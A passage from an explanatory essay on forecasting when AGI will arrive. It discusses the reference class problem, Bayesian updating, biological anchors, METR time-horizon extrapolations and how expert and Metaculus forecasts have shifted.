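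The 2022 tournament avoided this problem in one question by asking when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This makes the outcome easy to observe, but forecasters are then predicting one person's opinion rather than the technology itself. The median superforecaster put the chance at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms society to a comparable degree, the median superforecaster gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. Not everyone answered both questions, but Hadshar finds the same pattern among those who did.

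### What a probability means for a single event

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that we have the same kind of reason to expect tomorrow's sunrise as to expect not to draw the one black ball from among ten million white ones. He thought the two beliefs differed only in probability. Zabell describes two attacks on this view. Prevost and L'Huilier replied in 1799 that confidence in the sunrise is instinctive, and that even a child or an animal has it without calculating. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand later argued that the chance of drawing the black ball is the same for everyone, and that anyone who gives another figure is mistaken, whereas the probability of a sunrise varies from one person to another. The probability of AGI arriving by a given date is plainly more like that of the sunrise, because it also varies from person to person.

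Richard von Mises, a 20th-century mathematician, held that single events have no probability. He defined probability as the share of cases with a given result in a very long series of similar events, which he called a collective. An insurer can state the death rate among 40-year-old men, but von Mises held that "the probability of death" has no meaning for one particular man. By his standard, the 2036 question has no answer, because there is no long series of AI histories. This position is consistent, but it gives no guidance to a government or company that must decide now how much to prepare.

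Reichenbach, also a frequentist, allowed people to act on single cases by using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. But any event belongs to many groups, and its probability can change depending on which one we use. Hájek calls this the reference class problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. There may be no fact about which group is correct. For the 2036 question, comparing AGI to a mathematical conjecture gives about 4%, while comparing it to the ancient dream of flying to the Moon gives far below 1%. The narrowest group that contains AGI is AGI alone, which has no statistics.

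Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, but Hájek argues that versions of it affect all the other main interpretations of probability. In Karl Popper's propensity interpretation, for example, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so even a one-time event can have a probability. But a forecaster still has to specify the set-up. AI research as it stood at the end of 2026 may have a different tendency to produce AGI within ten years than AI research under strict new regulation. Choosing between these descriptions is the same problem as choosing a reference class.

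Most Bayesian forecasters treat the probability of a one-time event as a credence, or degree of belief. A credence of 2.6% means that the forecaster would consider 2.6 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2036. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that a person whose credences break the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. But the rules only require credences to be consistent with one another, so someone with a credence of 90% in AGI by 2036 can satisfy them as well as someone with 0.1%.

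If nothing else constrains credences, the reference class problem disappears, but so does any reason to follow one forecast over another. Hájek therefore says that the interpretations of probability that escape the problem do so by offering too little guidance. To justify 2.6%, a forecaster has to appeal to similar cases, and then choose which cases are similar. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so that AGI has a probability given each classification, and there is no single correct probability. He concedes that people must still decide which of these probabilities to act on.

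The same argument has arisen in medicine, where doctors have to apply statistics about groups to one patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat the resulting probabilities as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations to use, and that calling the result a credence doesn't solve it. This reply applies equally to Davidson, who describes his probabilities as degrees of belief but spends much of his report choosing reference classes.

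### Calibration instead of repetition

Nobody can repeat the arrival of AGI, but a forecaster can make predictions about many different events. They are well calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This series of forecasts is the closest substitute for repeated trials of one event. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that when a statistical system predicts many individual cases at once, purely statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across the whole set, though they can't solve it for one individual.

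A single result is very weak evidence of which forecaster was right. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036, the outcome will favour a forecast of 2.6% over one of 12.3% by a Bayes factor of only 1.11. If it does, the outcome will favour 12.3% by a factor of 4.7. With 100 independent questions of the same kind, the two forecasts would predict about 3 and 12 successes, which is enough to tell them apart. But each question would take ten years to settle, and someone would have to decide which questions about other technologies are of the same kind.

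Good calibration also doesn't show that any particular probability is well founded. Suppose one in ten ambitious research projects succeeds within a decade. A forecaster who gives every project 10% will be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones will succeed. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, reward forecasters who can tell likely successes from unlikely ones, but judging a forecaster this way also takes many settled questions.

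Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar says there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to forecasts over decades, or to events unlike those in their record. Someone who trusts their AGI forecasts because of that record is assuming that AGI belongs with the questions they have answered correctly, which is another choice of reference class.

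For questions that would take decades to settle, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but it doesn't penalize a mistake that all the forecasters share, because it compares their answers with each other's rather than with what happens.

Long-range forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known, and in this tournament the results were poor. In the later survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, which allows 30 more years. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. That difference probably comes from the wording of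 the question, since two extra years can hardly explain it. A forecaster whose probabilities change this much with the wording doesn't have a precise credence to calibrate.

Davidson proposes applying his framework to technologies that people in 1920 expected. This would provide long-range questions whose answers are now known, and it would test the method instead of the person who uses it. But whoever chose the inputs today would know which of those technologies had succeeded, and would have to keep that knowledge from influencing the choice.

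## How evidence of AI progress changes the prior

The person Davidson imagines has received only one message a year since 1956, so they don't know that AI systems can now write working software. To add that knowledge to a prior, a forecaster multiplies the odds of AGI by a Bayes factor. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 to 50% takes a factor of about 7 from Laplace's 12.3%, or about 37 from the 2.6% that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Whether the evidence is that strong is a matter of judgement. Several well-known forecasts instead build AI progress into the model from the start.

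### Odds and Bayes factors

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In this form, Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Laplace's rule gives a 10 in 81 probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, or odds of 10 to 71. Evidence would make those odds even if it were 7.1 times as probable given that AGI arrives by then as given that it doesn't.

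| First-trial probability | 2036 answer before the evidence | Factor needed to reach 50% | Answer after a factor of 3 | Answer after a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 7 | 30% | 58% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 17 | 15% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 107 | 2.7% | 8.6% |

Two people who agree that the evidence has a Bayes factor of 10 can still reach posterior probabilities of 58% and 9% if they start from different priors. On Jeffreys's scale, a Bayes factor of 37 is very strong evidence, and one of 107 falls in the highest grade.

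### Why the factor takes judgement

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing today's AI systems if AGI is at most ten years away, divided by the probability of seeing them if AGI is further away. Both probabilities can be calculated for a coin toss, because each hypothesis specifies the chance of heads. Forecasters can't do the same for AI, and they have no other histories in which to count how often such systems appeared ten years before AGI and how often a century before.

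The factor also depends on the prior. "No AGI by 2036" covers arrival in 2040, arrival in 2400 and no arrival at all, and rapid progress in the 2020s is more likely in the first of these cases than in the others. Suppose a forecaster thinks that progress like today's had a 50% chance of occurring if AGI arrives by 2036, a 30% chance if it arrives in the 40 years after that, and a 2% chance if it arrives later still. These numbers are invented, but they show how one set of judgements produces different factors:

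| First-trial probability | Answer before the evidence | Bayes factor | Answer after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 4.4 | 38% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 10.7 | 22% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 16.7 | 13% |

The cautious priors move furthest because they put most of their probability on very late dates, which this evidence counts against most heavily. The evidence reduces the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from 13 to less than three. If forecasters agree on the likelihoods, evidence about capabilities can therefore bring their answers closer together, which 70 years of failure could not do.

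### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes factors multiply only when each piece of evidence is independent of the others under both hypotheses. If three benchmarks each favour early AGI by a factor of 4, multiplying them gives 64, which would raise a prior of 2.6% to 63%. But a model that is good at one coding test is usually good at the next. If all three tests measure the same skill, the correct factor is close to 4 and the posterior is about 10%.

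The same problem occurs within a single benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR gives AI systems software tasks and runs each system several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if the runs were independent, all the runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so repeated runs mostly duplicate the first run's result.

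Under a standard formula, n results with pairwise correlation ρ carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent results. Eight runs with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.8 independent runs. Tasks also resemble one another. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as four.

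No such formula exists for the larger question of how much a mathematics score adds to a coding score as evidence about AGI. A forecaster can combine the scores into one index and estimate a single factor for it, or look for results that might have gone the other way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two results point towards a later date, and they probably deserve more weight than another coding score if the forecaster has already counted the coding benchmarks.

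A forecaster who counts trials in computing power also risks counting some evidence twice, because part of the progress on benchmarks comes from computing power that those trials already include.

### Biological anchors

Cotra based her 2020 prior over the computing power that transformative AI requires on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. She gave 65% of the weight to three anchors based on training a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. These three differed in how much work each training example involves. She gave 5% to the computation in one human lifetime, 10% to a comparison with the size of the human genome, and 10% to all the computation in the evolution of animals. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of the anchors was right.

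If the prior covers how much compute transformative AI would require, the probability that it arrives by a given year is the share of the prior below the amount a developer could afford by then. The compute required also falls as algorithms improve. Forecasters rule out the amounts that developers have already used without success, then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

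As a simplified example of this step, suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between 10²⁴ FLOP, Davidson's figure for a human brain's first 30 years, and 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution. The largest known training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, covers the first 2.7 of these, or 16% of the prior. Removing that part raises the probability of each remaining order of magnitude from 5.9% to 7.0%. On the path where spending reaches $100 billion by 2036, the largest run grows by another 3.1 orders of magnitude, giving a 22% probability of transformative AI by then.

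Unlike in Davidson's model, failure here raises the forecast for the next step, because the range has an upper limit. The same was true for the researchers with 100 approaches, exactly one of which works.

The sharp cut also assumes that AGI would have appeared as soon as anyone used enough computing power. If developers need some years to learn how to use that much, amounts of computing power they have only just reached should keep part of their probability. The cut also ignores what the large training runs produced, removing the same part of the prior whether a run led to a useless system or an excellent programmer.

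Cotra took capabilities into account in her later revisions. In 2020 her median date was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. Going from 15% to 35% is a Bayes factor of 3. The same factor would raise Davidson-style forecasts of 2.6% only to 7.5%, so most of the gap between her 35% and those forecasts was already in the priors. In 2023 she gave a median of 2036 for a different event, AI that could do 99% of current fully remote jobs.

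### From METR's time horizons to a date

Another kind of model extrapolates what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to those times. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

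To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to assume a current horizon, a doubling time and the horizon that AGI requires. Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours and the requirement is a working year of 2,000 hours. The ratio is 125, which takes log₂ 125, or about 7, doublings. METR (2026) published three doubling times in January:

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
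|---|---|---|
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |

The three figures cover the same recent models and differ mainly in how far back the trend line goes. The oldest values in the longest series also come from an earlier set of tasks. The dates range from the start of 2028 to early 2030, counting from May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

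The starting point is at the limit of what METR could then measure. METR warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and, according to Newsroom America, added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

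If the true current horizon is half the estimate, the forecast moves later by only one doubling, or three to six and a half months. The forecast depends more on the required reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only a little over one hour at 80%. Starting from one hour, it takes 11 doublings to reach 2,000 hours, or between 2.7 and 5.9 years.

Davidson's definition of AGI also requires AI to do virtually any cognitive task, while METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon for the slowest kinds of cognitive work is a hundredth of the horizon for software, closing that gap takes another 6.6 doublings. Starting from a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, all the doublings together would then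 take 3.3 to 7.3 years, ending between 2029 and 2033.

All these dates fall before the end of 2036. Even the simple 2,000-hour date would fall later only if the doubling time averaged about 550 days, nearly three times METR's slowest estimate. A forecaster's answer to the 2036 question therefore depends mostly on how far they trust the extrapolation. If they give it a 10% chance of being right and otherwise keep the 2.6%, their combined probability is about 12%. If they give it a 50% chance, the combined probability is 51%. They still need the prior for the cases in which the trend breaks or the horizon turns out to measure the wrong thing.

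### Priors inside the time-horizon estimates

METR's own estimates contained a kind of prior until March 2026. For each AI system, METR's curve has a slope β, which describes how quickly success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that its program had by mistake maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

instead of the log-likelihood alone. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation. Dividing by 10 shows what it amounts to. The penalty becomes β²/10, which is, apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 5. METR's estimates were therefore the peak of a posterior whose prior favoured a slope of zero, at which the length of a task would make no difference.

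Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, which delays the forecast dates by one or two months. METR found no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but pulling them towards their average improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit. The predictions kept improving as METR pulled harder, and were best when every system had the same slope. A strong prior about what AI systems have in common therefore worked better than estimating each system's slope from its own data alone.

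The assumed shape of the trend matters more. A Bayesian refit posted online, with data up to December 2025, compared four curves for the growth in ability, of which one levelled off and two accelerated. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a one-month horizon, and the curve that levelled off almost never reached it. When the data can't distinguish between the shapes, the forecaster's prior over them largely determines the date.

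Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its steepest point was in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best systems of June 2025 had horizons of under two hours, so this one would level off below four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few months later, which showed that the curve was wrong. Ge and colleagues did not present it as a rigorous forecast, however, and their broader point that a good fit to past data doesn't show which curve will hold still stands.

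*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues the opposite. It compares AI systems with the reliability people achieve on tasks of the same length, instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. The horizon has grown more steeply on that measure, and faster-than-exponential growth has more support.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for every extrapolation, because nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unevenly with task length between 30 hours and 2,000.

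### Benchmarks and real research

The doubling time could also shorten if AI speeds up AI research. METR studied this inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the factor was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

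Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and could overstate the real improvement.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart overstates AI progress on real work by a lot. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about the work their AI systems do inside the companies. He finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems completed at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work is less clearly specified than METR's tasks, and success is harder to check.

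Both findings can be correct, because fast progress on checkable tasks is compatible with slow progress on messy ones. They should affect a forecast of AGI differently, since AGI has to handle both kinds of task. A forecaster who takes METR's result as evidence for early AGI should give it a smaller Bayes factor if Naam is right, because rapid gains on benchmarks would then be quite likely even if AGI were decades away.

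### Multiplying the steps

A 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different result by splitting the forecast into ten steps. They asked for the chance that AI could do nearly all human work cheaply, including physical work, by 2043. The steps and their probabilities were:

- Researchers invent the necessary algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%).
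- The cost of running it falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work (16%).
- Cheap and capable robots exist in large numbers (60%).
- Production of chips and power grows enormously (46%).
- Regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and economic depression don't derail the process (70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95%).

The product is 0.4%. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them is valid in principle.

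Critics doubted that people can supply such numbers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many necessary stages, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product whatever the subject. The ten probabilities here give the same product as 58% per step. At 80% per step the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%, so modest caution at every stage greatly lowers the product. By the fifth step, the forecaster also has to imagine a world in which AI has already done better than they expected four times, which should make them more optimistic about the remaining steps, particularly as capable AI could help design the chips and robots.

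Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Davidson's AGI is software, so it doesn't need robots or enormous numbers of chips. Leaving out those two steps raises the product to about 1.4%, which is still very low. Most of the reduction comes from the first three steps, whose joint probability is under 4%. A critic who wants a much higher answer has to dispute those three numbers, which the essay's format makes easy to identify.

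### How forecasters have revised their dates

AI researchers' survey forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, by amounts that depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates in the later survey are 69 years apart, although the events sound similar.

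In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast earlier. Its model uses time horizons to predict when AI can take over coding, which is a narrower event than AGI. Part of the change came from a new judgement about what automation requires, not from a faster measured trend. The group lowered the required horizon from three years of work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the group's doubling time of about four months.

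On the forecasting platform Metaculus, by contrast, the community's date for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a short list of tests, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. An aggregate date only a few years away tends to move later as months pass without the event, so the change does not necessarily mean that forecasters thought AI progress was slowing. It is still evidence against the idea that every forecast has been moving earlier.

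In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI under a demanding definition: AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if so. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, rather than the 50% that the conditional date alone might suggest. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect the experts to revise towards earlier dates, but the results are weaker evidence about performance in occupations than about performance on benchmarks.

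| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

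People responded differently to METR's study of Anthropic, depending on what they already expected. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it moved many people towards earlier dates. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the level of AI-driven speed-up that it calls "dramatic acceleration". Thezvi changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected such a result, so his short timeline and the study should not count as two separate reasons for an early date.

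### Broad and narrow distributions

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a very wide range of dates. His own distribution has a median of 2038, with 80% of the probability between 3 and 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord argues against a narrow range mainly by pointing to disagreement. Informed people with different kinds of expertise give very different dates, and someone who adopts a narrow range has to believe almost everyone outside it is mistaken. Many of these people also have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known author of *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, and he puts only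 a 27% chance on arrival by the end of 2028, his most likely year. Ord thinks a mixture of several experts' distributions would be reasonable. Such a mixture is a hyperprior, so its weights should change as evidence comes in.

A wide distribution can still imply strong evidence. Ord estimates that Kokotajlo's curve gives a 76% chance by January 2037. Ignoring differences in definition, the odds are 117 times those implied by the 2.6%. Ord's own curve gives a little under 50% by the end of 2036. If we take that as 45%, his odds are 30 times those implied by the 2.6%. Kokotajlo and Ord therefore either treat AI progress as very strong evidence or start from a much higher prior than Davidson does.

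People who prefer a narrower distribution can question whether disagreement among forecasters justifies a wide one. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, and combining forecasts of different events produces a spread that doesn't measure uncertainty about any one of them. If some forecasters have repeatedly underestimated measurable progress, they also deserve less weight. One respondent to Ord gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and didn't think that deferring to other experts should make his forecast much later. He added that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, which is a reason to plan for them but doesn't make them more probable.

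The time-horizon trend is the strongest support for a narrow range, because quite different assumptions about doubling time and required task length give dates within a few years of each other. But that agreement holds only if the trend continues, 2,000-hour tasks behave like 16-hour tasks, and skill at software carries over to other work. A forecaster who gives each of these conditions an independent 80% chance gives all three together about a 51% chance, and needs to spread the remaining 49% over a wide range of dates.
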